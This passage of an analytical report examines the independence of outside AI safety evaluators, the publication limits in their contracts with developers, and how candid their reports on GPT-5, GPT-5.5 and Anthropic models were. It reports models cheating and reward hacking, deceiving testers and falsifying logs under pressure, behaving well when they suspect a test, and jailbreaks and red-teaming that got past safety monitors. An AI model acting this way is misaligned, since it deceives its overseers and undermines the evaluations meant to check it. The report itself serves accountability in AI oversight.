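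METR's small size makes these conflicts harder to avoid. It has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. A large accounting firm can replace an auditor who has a friend at the client. But if METR has only a few people who can assess a developer's internal systems, and several have friends at the company, removing them all might mean cancelling the assessment.

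Gyges goes further and accuses METR of complicity in Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because METR did not publicly correct him. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* had described METR's role modestly, but it was about informal early pilots, so it doesn't address Gyges's complaint about METR's silence in September 2026.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. This seems like a good and fairly cheap idea. An outsider would then judge the conflicts, instead of METR guessing what a reasonable outsider would think.

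There is some evidence that these ties have not made METR uncritical. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A tester protecting its friends would have put this more gently. But one harsh review cannot rule out leniency elsewhere, especially in judgments that depend on records only METR and Anthropic have seen.

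### Effective altruism and shared beliefs

Curi also reports complaints about evaluators' links to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity, and for years they and their donors have funded much of the research on preventing this. Bak-Coleman says many of the Forum's members grew with the movement's money. He names the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online, as one of a few exceptions.

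Shared beliefs differ from the other ties because nobody gains anything from them. Disclosing them does little to help, and nobody would want an evaluator to recuse itself for holding an opinion about AI. METR still discloses its opinion, warning on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people.

Beliefs probably have the most influence on what testers choose to study. METR looks for signs that developers could lose control of their models, while an organisation that cared most about fraud or discrimination would test for those. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed systems of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. A report can be candid about the risks it covers and still omit these harms. Safety nonprofits sometimes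 study everyday harms, however, as Transluce did in its study of mental health.

Some critics fear that effective altruists will exaggerate the dangers of AI, while others fear that they will go easy on companies such as Anthropic. Both could be right, since an evaluator might overestimate how soon AI will become dangerous and also be too ready to trust a developer whose staff share that worry. If researchers at Anthropic and METR make the same mistaken assumption about how an AI system would misbehave, a METR review is unlikely to expose it, even if the reviewers are honest and have no financial interest in the result.

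The usual remedy is to use several evaluators with differing viewpoints, as the AI Evaluator Forum itself asks developers to do. But if most evaluators come from the same movement, a developer could hire four and get nearly the same opinion from each. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers, and the alternatives under discussion include businesses that already evaluate AI, such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and fail to measure, for example, how often models create software vulnerabilities. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so this was partly a sales pitch, but people inside a close-knit field may be slow to make such criticisms.

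### Whether contractors have the same ties

Contractors recruit from the same small pool of experts as nonprofits, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to have fewer friends and former colleagues at developers. Some of the contractors' known ties are closer than those of the nonprofits. Gray Swan's chief scientist sits on OpenAI's board, while METR's investigator is married to a board member of OpenAI's foundation. Goodfire took investment from Anthropic before it began assessing OpenAI.

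Critics have found so much about nonprofits partly because these groups publish a lot about themselves. METR, Transluce and FAR.AI all have public policies on independence, and METR's reports include disclosures about its staff. Bak-Coleman's map covers the Forum's members, so it leaves out consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture. A long list of conflicts for METR and none for Accenture is therefore poor evidence that Accenture has fewer. It is also poor evidence that Accenture is hiding any, because a company may have strict internal rules that it doesn't publish.

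Deloitte has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for at least part of its business. As a financial auditor, it must prevent the staff on an audit from owning shares in the client and deal with their family ties to the client's managers. But these rules apply to its audit clients and do not automatically cover a team that helps an AI developer build a test for biological risk. Accenture does not audit company accounts, so the auditors' rules give no assurance about its evaluators.

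Contractors could also answer the charge by having someone else check them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The article is about a White House accord in which AI companies, including Anthropic, promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, meaning that a separate body has checked the firm's competence and procedures. Schellman would therefore gain if accreditation became compulsory. *Fortune* published the article and disclosed this interest next to Desai's name.

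Accreditation would suit contractors, because the accrediting body could inspect staff conflicts without making them public. The public would then have to trust that body, and the firms it accredits often pay it. More simply, developers could require the same staff disclosures from every outside tester, whether charity or company, and print them in the system card. Each tester would report its staff's recent jobs, current job talks and close family at the developer or its rivals, and any shares they hold in those companies.

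## What the contracts let testers publish

A tester's agreement with the developer determines how much the tester can disclose about its findings, its access and who paid it. Most of these agreements are private, but OpenAI has published parts of some contracts, and METR, Apollo and Transluce have each described terms they accepted. These documents show a good deal about who can keep a finding from the public and on what grounds.

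### The clauses OpenAI published in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test its models before release. It called the excerpts illustrative and cut some of the text, so any one contract may be stricter or more permissive than the excerpts.

One excerpt defines confidential information to include anything the tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or research, as well as the tester's own "work product". The tester must keep all of it in strict confidence and use it only to do the job for OpenAI. Even a result that the tester reached by its own methods is therefore confidential from the start.

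Another excerpt gives back a limited right to publish. The tester may use its work for non-commercial research, teaching and academic papers, provided it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI must also review the text and approve it in writing before anyone else sees it.

OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are sensible reasons to read a draft. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI to those reasons or set a deadline for its reply. The wording would let OpenAI refuse approval because a finding was embarrassing, or take so long to answer that the model was out of date. OpenAI may never have done either, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because a tester could not freely announce that OpenAI had refused.

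The contract gives extra protection to results from unreleased models. It treats a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released that particular version by the day the tester proposes to publish. Suppose a tester examines three checkpoints in June, and OpenAI releases the third in August. Only the first two are then still non-public. If those two behaved badly and the third did not, the tester would need permission to publish that comparison, even though readers might want to know how late the problem was fixed and how.

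The same clause affects capability evaluations even more. Testers often run these on versions without safeguards, which OpenAI does not release, so the results stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of the information a model can provide about viruses could help someone make a weapon. But the clause applies equally to a one-line conclusion that would not help anyone do so.

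The agreement's terms are confidential, so a tester bound by them could not reveal, without permission, what access it was promised or what OpenAI could cut from its report. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract similarly stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI has now published some of its clauses. Testers can discuss those, because the confidentiality terms don't cover information that becomes public through no fault of their own, but they still can't discuss the unpublished ones.

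### The two-year limit

A third excerpt is less restrictive. The tester's duty of confidence ends two years after receiving the information, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. This excerpt probably comes from a different agreement, because it refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" where the other two refer to a "Supplier".

Information that a tester received in August 2025 would be free to publish in August 2027. That is roughly a dozen models later at the release pace Kalkar and colleagues estimate. The finding might still interest historians and anyone checking whether an old system card was honest, but it would come too late to affect the tested model's release.

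The exception for trade secrets could also last a very long time. OpenAI's training methods would easily qualify as trade secrets. A finding that a model deceived its testers seems less likely to qualify, but a small tester might not want to argue that in court against a company with OpenAI's resources.

This excerpt also lets a researcher publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without OpenAI's approval. A tester with such a contract could wait for the release, repeat its tests on the public model and publish what it found. It could not warn anyone before the release, and it would lose any results that depended on special access, such as access to a version without safeguards.

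Finally, the tester may disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A law that required testers to report their findings would therefore override much of the secrecy in this agreement. The exception does not cover a tester that warns a regulator voluntarily.

### The same clauses for charities and companies

The contract excerpts are written for any "Supplier", with no distinction between nonprofits and businesses, so they are the most direct evidence available of what commercial testers sign. OpenAI lists METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on o1 as work that it reviewed and then allowed the testers to publish.

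But the same wording can affect contractors and nonprofits differently. METR does not sell anything, so it could easily show that a report was non-commercial. When Irregular publishes a report, it also shows potential customers what it can do. OpenAI evidently did not object to this for GPT-5, but a company that sells testing has a less secure right to publish if its client could call the report marketing. Apollo and Transluce now have products too, so they may face the same difficulty despite their missions.

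Testers also differ in whether they ask for the right to publish. A nonprofit that exists to inform the public has a strong reason to reject a job it can't write about, while a consultancy hired to improve a developer's internal test may never ask. The nonprofit may therefore end up publishing more, even when both start from the same standard contract.

OpenAI has published fuller terms for subcontractors who help with its professional services for customers. *Professional Services Security Measures* requires their staff to accept written duties of confidentiality and bars them from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. These rules don't cover model testers. A developer that imposed the second rule on a testing firm would protect its secrets from rivals, but it would also make the firm's specialists dependent on one client at a time, which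 in the incentive model means they have more to lose by being candid.

A tester can avoid all these clauses by not signing anything. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's past assessments and marks each one as a partnership or as having "No company involvement". Its work on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models has the second label. Anyone can download these models, so METR needed nobody's permission to test them or publish the results. But it could study only the models, which don't reveal whether a developer monitors its own AI agents or what those agents have done recently.

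### METR's week of notice

METR negotiated much better terms in spring 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which did depend on the companies' internal information. METR says it sent the four developers a draft of the public report a week before it planned to publish, and told them explicitly that this was notice, not a request for approval. During that week it made small corrections and added some information that the companies offered.

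If a developer does not reply, the report still appears on schedule under METR's arrangement unless METR decides to change it, whereas the 2025 clauses prevent publication.

Some material was still redacted from the report before publication. METR had to judge whether each redaction was relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective decision. If it thought the redactions mattered, it attached a "qualified" statement to warn readers. It admits that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a warning because it did not think they met that standard. A report without a warning may therefore still have redactions that METR considered unimportant.

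This is a reasonable compromise, because a note beside every missing detail would make a report tiresome to read and might give away the secrets. But METR could easily have published a count of the redactions for each company, so that readers could see whether one company had removed far more details than another.

The arrangement's weaker part was the "silent exit option", which let a company leave the exercise without a public announcement. METR says it offered this because its work depends on good relations with developers, and few testers admit so plainly that their need for access affected a study's design.

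If a company can leave without the report disclosing it, the report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies join, each has a one in five chance of a serious problem, and any company with such a problem leaves before publication. On average one company would leave, and the report would describe the remaining four as free of serious problems. Readers would mistake the companies that had passed for a sample of the industry.

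All four companies stayed in METR's report even though it warned about rogue deployments. The option to leave silently may also have persuaded them to join, because a company's lawyers would worry about headlines if it later had to withdraw publicly. For a first attempt, four companies with a silent exit are probably better than one or two without it. A silent exit would be harder to defend in a regular series of reports, because companies could use each report to judge when to leave.

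### Terms for the embedded assessments

Outsiders working inside OpenAI can learn far more than testers who have only a model checkpoint, so the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments cover in more detail what assessors may disclose outside the company.

In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that it wanted time to fix any problems the assessors found before they published them. OpenAI turned this request into a protocol on "responsible disclosure periods" in its announcement of 16 November.

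Security researchers have long delayed publishing the flaws they find. Someone who discovers a flaw in a web browser typically tells the maker first and waits, often for about 90 days, so that users have the repair before criminals learn of the flaw. The same reasoning applies to a new jailbreak, but less well to a finding that a developer trained a model carelessly, since nobody can exploit that information and the public might want to act on it. A 90-day wait would also be longer than the typical gap between releases, so a report on one model might appear after its successor.

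Transluce has given the fullest account of its terms. Its pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and study the internal tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They will see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI staff use. They may also run some of Transluce's own tests on these models.

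Transluce will have editorial control over its report. OpenAI will receive the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions meaningfully affect a conclusion, Transluce can say so. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

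The right to publish a list of refused requests matters because a developer faces no consequences for refusing in private. If the list is public, readers can judge whether the developer had something to hide. The list also protects the tester, which can use it to explain a thin report without accusing anyone of bad faith.

One severe restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found that such a model lied to OpenAI's researchers every day, Transluce would have to leave this out of its public report. Apollo has argued that some of the worst failures could happen during this kind of internal use, so the rule keeps from the public some of the findings that embedding was supposed to provide.

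The finding would still reach the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, because Transluce will give the committee an unredacted version. Its members could press the company to act. This is a safeguard, but it depends on the committee's willingness to confront OpenAI's management, and the public could not tell whether it had done so.

Transluce will take any disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the same committee. If that does not work, it can approach the committee directly. There is no outside arbitrator. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

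Apollo's pilot is longer, at four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about it. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms, Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims, and will list the questions it could not assess.

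OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The 2025 excerpt did not rule out requests made for that reason. The rule will be hard to enforce, because embarrassing information inside an AI company is usually also confidential. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors had missed a third of a model's attempts at subversion, OpenAI could ask it to remove the figure and the examples, arguing that they reveal how the monitors work. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain that readers could no longer check it, but they would then have to rely more on Apollo's reputation than on its evidence.

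Apollo Research puts great value on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the 2025 excerpts, the terms of the agreement were secret. If a tester can describe its restrictions, it has less need to get its way on every one, because readers can discount its report accordingly.

The published terms for METR cover what it will study more than what it may publish. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. It will choose its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

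Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, and will report mainly to them. It will publish what it learns as the work progresses, but this is looser than Apollo's commitment to two reports on four stated claims. OpenAI could benefit greatly from Goodfire's work even if the public never learned much from it.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally makes someone wait before moving between a company and its assessors. For the pilots, the most useful version would bar assessors from taking a job at OpenAI for some time after the report appears. This would directly address the problem of evaluators who hope for a job offer, although a wait of a few weeks would deter few of them.

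The terms meet only some of what outsiders have asked for. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce has a way to escalate concerns. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly schedule while its pilot lasts, but neither organization's pilot is continuous. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for public findings, methods and terms. Transluce, which chairs the Forum, has published its terms in advance and plans to describe its methods, but it accepted a ban on publishing some of its findings.

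Transluce may have been right to accept the pilot, because it might otherwise have lost the larger assessment planned for 2027. But developers will notice which of the Forum's conditions its members will give up.

### Employees who talk to testers

Some of the most useful information inside a company is not written down. An engineer may mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, or that nobody takes a certain test seriously. Apollo may publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

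There is a fair case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a report that relied on remarks over lunch would be easy to attack. The rule also encourages assessors to look for the monitor's logs, which are better evidence than an engineer's memory.

When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to a statement, OpenAI may be able to guess who made it. If only three people knew that a monitor was off, for example, OpenAI could narrow the source to those three. An employee who foresees this may say nothing. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

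Employees had recent reason to be careful, because in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, had also helped investigate the attack.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They respond to several explanations that were circulating, including that they had leaked information to The Information for an article about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They deny this and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs.

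They also do not believe that their contacts with outside organisations went beyond their jobs. They say the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it during the work. Korbak tried to follow the existing policies and considered close communication necessary for the outsiders' trust. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, which also required talking to people elsewhere. By their account, he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior staff supported him.

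The third explanation involved an executive's email account, which Wang had permission to use for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

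These accounts come from people defending their conduct, and OpenAI's records could confirm or contradict much of what they say. Wang's request to the IT department and Balesni's conversations with his managers should both have left a trace. The question about Korbak is harder to settle because it depends on what the policy was during a few hectic weeks when it was changing.

Even if the three are right about every detail, OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what outside evaluators receive. A developer that gives outsiders deep access will stop giving any if it can't control what they get. If employees could pass anything to friends at METR or Apollo, the company's security would depend on each employee's judgment. Such sharing could also undermine the redaction rules, since evaluators would already have the information. But the case for punishing an employee is much weaker when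 the rules were unclear and the contact was part of the job.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) presents the firings as evidence that it is dangerous to rely on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers to speak out, and so sympathizes with the researchers. But the argument holds even if the researchers were not whistleblowers, because outside testers depend on the developer's staff to point out what the testers have missed, and staff who are unsure what they may say will tend to say less.

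The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it an embedded evaluator the following month. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety groups. The November protocols provide written rules for this, but their pre-approved employees and formal attestations are far from the close, trusting collaboration that Korbak and colleagues wanted to protect.

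### How far the access falls short of the promise

None of the published terms gives evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said early on that the pilot did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

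Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator with access might find an engineer's complaint about a test that every official document describes as sound. The evaluator would also see personal conversations and secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has some reason to refuse general access. It could instead let assessors search the channels where staff discuss the models being assessed.

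Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that the assessments do not fulfil Altman's promise. He accepts that they may fulfil a different promise that OpenAI made under the White House accord on outside auditors.

OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under assessment. Starting with a pilot is reasonable when outside testers could see a company's most valuable secrets. But the lack of standards does not explain the gap, because Altman's promise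 was clear enough without them.

In early December the disagreement extended to Apollo's assessment, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". That scope would cover some of the first of Apollo's four claims and leave little basis for judging the others, such as whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims and less than OpenAI had offered in its announcement.

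Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's announcement described the access for the first stage of Apollo's work, and a company might sensibly begin with one training run and add others later. If OpenAI has told Apollo that the scope will grow, it could settle most of the argument by publishing the schedule.

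Apollo's complaint is also an early use of its right to describe the limits on its testing. A tester under the 2025 clauses would have needed OpenAI's permission to make it, and readers might have learned of the narrow scope only from a cautious sentence in the final report, if at all. Chen's response suggests that using this right can strain a tester's relationship with OpenAI. Apollo still has several months of work to do at OpenAI and may hope to sell the company its monitoring tool, so it had a lot to lose by complaining. Other testers will have a reason to complain publicly if OpenAI now widens Apollo's access, but they will probably stay quiet if it leaves Apollo out of the next round.

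## How candid the published reports are

OpenAI's 2025 contract clauses let it block a tester's report, so a report with little detail may reflect OpenAI's choice as much as the tester's. Even so, the published reports are the only part of this work that most outsiders can read. The fairest comparison is between testers that examined the same model, and the best-documented case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but its testers' reports are still informative.

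### Four testers on GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work by METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular. All four tested gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, and compared it with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Apollo and SecureBio also tested a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trains not to refuse requests.

| Tester | What it tested | What it found | Limits it stated | Its own publication |
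|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage their work, or copy itself and run outside anyone's control | All three unlikely; a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, against 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 | No rigorous defence against deliberate underperformance; access came too late to prevent harm from internal use | Full report |
| Apollo | Covert and deceptive behaviour, in 26 evaluations | Deception in about 4% of runs, against 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version | Rate-limited access to the model's reasoning; the model often suspected a test | None on OpenAI's list |
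| SecureBio | Knowledge and planning that could help someone make a biological weapon | Similar to o3, and better than most human experts on written tests | Results on one task varied strongly with the model's configuration | None on OpenAI's list |
| Irregular | Hacking | Solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones | None, apart from a cap of 50 turns per challenge | Short post |

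The last column relies on OpenAI's November 2025 list of testers' own reports. OpenAI may have meant the list only as examples, so Apollo and SecureBio may have published reports that it omits.

All four testers reached broadly reassuring conclusions, but the published reports differ in how much of the awkward evidence they show. METR was unusually frank about what it had taken on trust. Its conclusions relied on assertions from OpenAI, including that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The card prints these assertions beside the assumptions they support, so readers can see which conclusions depend on OpenAI being right.

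METR also pointed out that testing just before release comes too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use, and OpenAI printed this criticism in its own document. Apollo later made the same point about internal use.

OpenAI's card is less informative about METR's other findings. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that its AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had "detected many cases of the model cheating". The card mentions only that METR's full report includes examples of reward hacking. The statements are consistent, but someone who read only the card would not know that METR had found many cases.

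In SecureBio's part of the card, the summary softens a result without saying anything false. According to the summary, the helpful-only model was slightly weaker than o3's equivalent on two evaluations, slightly stronger on one and nearly identical on another. The figures further down show that it was stronger at designing DNA fragments that evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders, scoring 0.58 against 0.49 for o3's equivalent. A biosecurity expert would probably care more about this result than any of the other three. The softening is mild, since the card does give the figures, and readers can't tell whether SecureBio or OpenAI chose the wording.

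Apollo reported that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a typical test looks like or what the grader wanted, which undermines Apollo's own headline result because the model's good behaviour could have been an attempt to pass. Apollo also showed how much the rate of deception depended on the instructions. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, it did so 3.4 percent of the time with an ordinary goal, and 20.7 percent when Apollo told it that the goal was the only measure of its success. Apollo does not seem to have flattered the model, since it measured a drop in deception similar to the one OpenAI found in its separate monitoring of realistic conversations, from about 4.8 percent of responses with o3 to 2.1 percent with GPT-5.

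Irregular published a post under its own name, with "Irregular x OpenAI" in the title. Irregular praised GPT-5's ability to plan and carry out several steps, criticised it for sometimes finding the right path and then not taking it, and concluded that the model "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". But the post doesn't give success rates, the limits of the test or the terms of the engagement, and it refers readers to four pages of OpenAI's system card for the details. The developer's document is more candid than the tester's here, so the five-part measure can overstate the value of a tester publishing under its own name.

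METR still does best by that measure. It reported adverse findings and the limits of its test, published a full report, and discloses on its website what it accepts from developers. None of the four recorded an outright disagreement with OpenAI about the model, perhaps because they had none. Irregular also had less need for caveats than METR or Apollo, because it is clear whether a model has retrieved the hidden file in a hacking challenge, while a judgment about whether it might deceive its developers depends on many assumptions.

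### Attacks on the same safeguards

The GPT-5 system card allows a closer comparison because FAR.AI, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute all attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that caps its income from developers, spent 80 hours over one week testing OpenAI's safeguards. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way around the monitoring system, though this badly degraded the model's answers. It found no way to get high-quality answers past every layer. Contestants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1 percent. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and judged that its monitor would have blocked 58 of them and that the other two were not real successes.

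The AI Security Institute found an attack that evaded every layer of defense. OpenAI wrote that it was patching the flaw and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account.

The government institute found the worst flaw, which neither FAR.AI, a nonprofit, nor Gray Swan, a company, had reported. This does not show that either held anything back. OpenAI had given the institute privileged access to the design of its monitor, its policy on biological content and the monitor models' chains of thought, which made weaknesses easier to find. That access probably mattered more here than who was paying the testers.

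OpenAI wrote all three accounts, and FAR.AI's criticism lost the most detail. The card mentions that FAR.AI assessed "potential remaining risks and brittle components" and refers readers to a later section on residual risk. That section doesn't attribute any of the risks to FAR.AI, so readers can't tell which ones FAR.AI raised or whether it agreed with OpenAI that the safeguards had sufficiently reduced them.

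The most favourable assessment came from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its red team concluded that the model had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. The team had substantial evidence, from more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations, and it also criticised how the model responded to some people in mental distress. But OpenAI does not mention Microsoft's investment alongside the assessment.

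### GPT-5.5 and a test at two developers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the nonprofit SecureBio evaluated biological capabilities and the contractor Irregular evaluated hacking, the same jobs they had done for GPT-5 eight months earlier. OpenAI evidently did not punish either of them for what they wrote about GPT-5, but neither had written anything that would have hurt the company much.

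The GPT-5.5 card is not a good test of whether contractors are less candid than nonprofits, because the two testers again studied different dangers. If SecureBio's account had more caveats than Irregular's, that could be because biology is harder to test. The card is also a poor guide to how much either group had to say, since OpenAI gives SecureBio's evaluation less than a page.

METR's list of model evaluations goes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with no entry for GPT-5.5. For part of that time, METR was working with OpenAI and three other companies on its *Frontier Risk Report*, so the gap may reflect how it chose to use its staff and doesn't suggest a falling-out with OpenAI.

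A better comparison from 2026 involves the same tester at two developers. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent system and had also found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR was therefore willing to disclose that both companies' systems had flaws, and both companies continued to work with it. If a security firm repeated both tests on the same publication terms, the results would come much closer to comparing a contractor with a nonprofit.

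### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews contain some of the strongest criticism an outside tester has made of a developer it works with.

METR's early reports carefully set out what it had seen. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR knew what would be withheld from the public. In its March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately.

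In May, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR faulted the overall argument and a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published an updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), alongside the original, with an appendix describing the differences. Readers can see how the review changed after METR dealt with the company, and any tester could copy this safeguard with little effort.

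The harshest review, from October, was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

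Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company "very unlikely". METR's review accepts the report's overall conclusion that the risk is low, but rejects much of the confidence behind that claim about misalignment. Anthropic could accurately quote METR's agreement, but a reader who saw only that quote would not learn the reason for it. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the conclusion becomes less reassuring as they improve.

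Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter any conclusion. Both Anthropic and METR deserve credit for this. The reviewers also called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

On 5 November METR published two more documents, based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

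The other document assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as the year before, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Dario Amodei's public calls for a slowdown. METR opens the assessment by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and had already disclosed that one evaluator had talked with Anthropic about a job.

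The October and November documents suggest a trade-off between how much access METR gets and how much of the evidence readers see. Anthropic removed nothing in October, when METR had little access, but the November document left out most of the best evidence from METR's more extensive access. METR was very candid about the redactions, but a list of them does not let anyone else judge whether its conclusion is right. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

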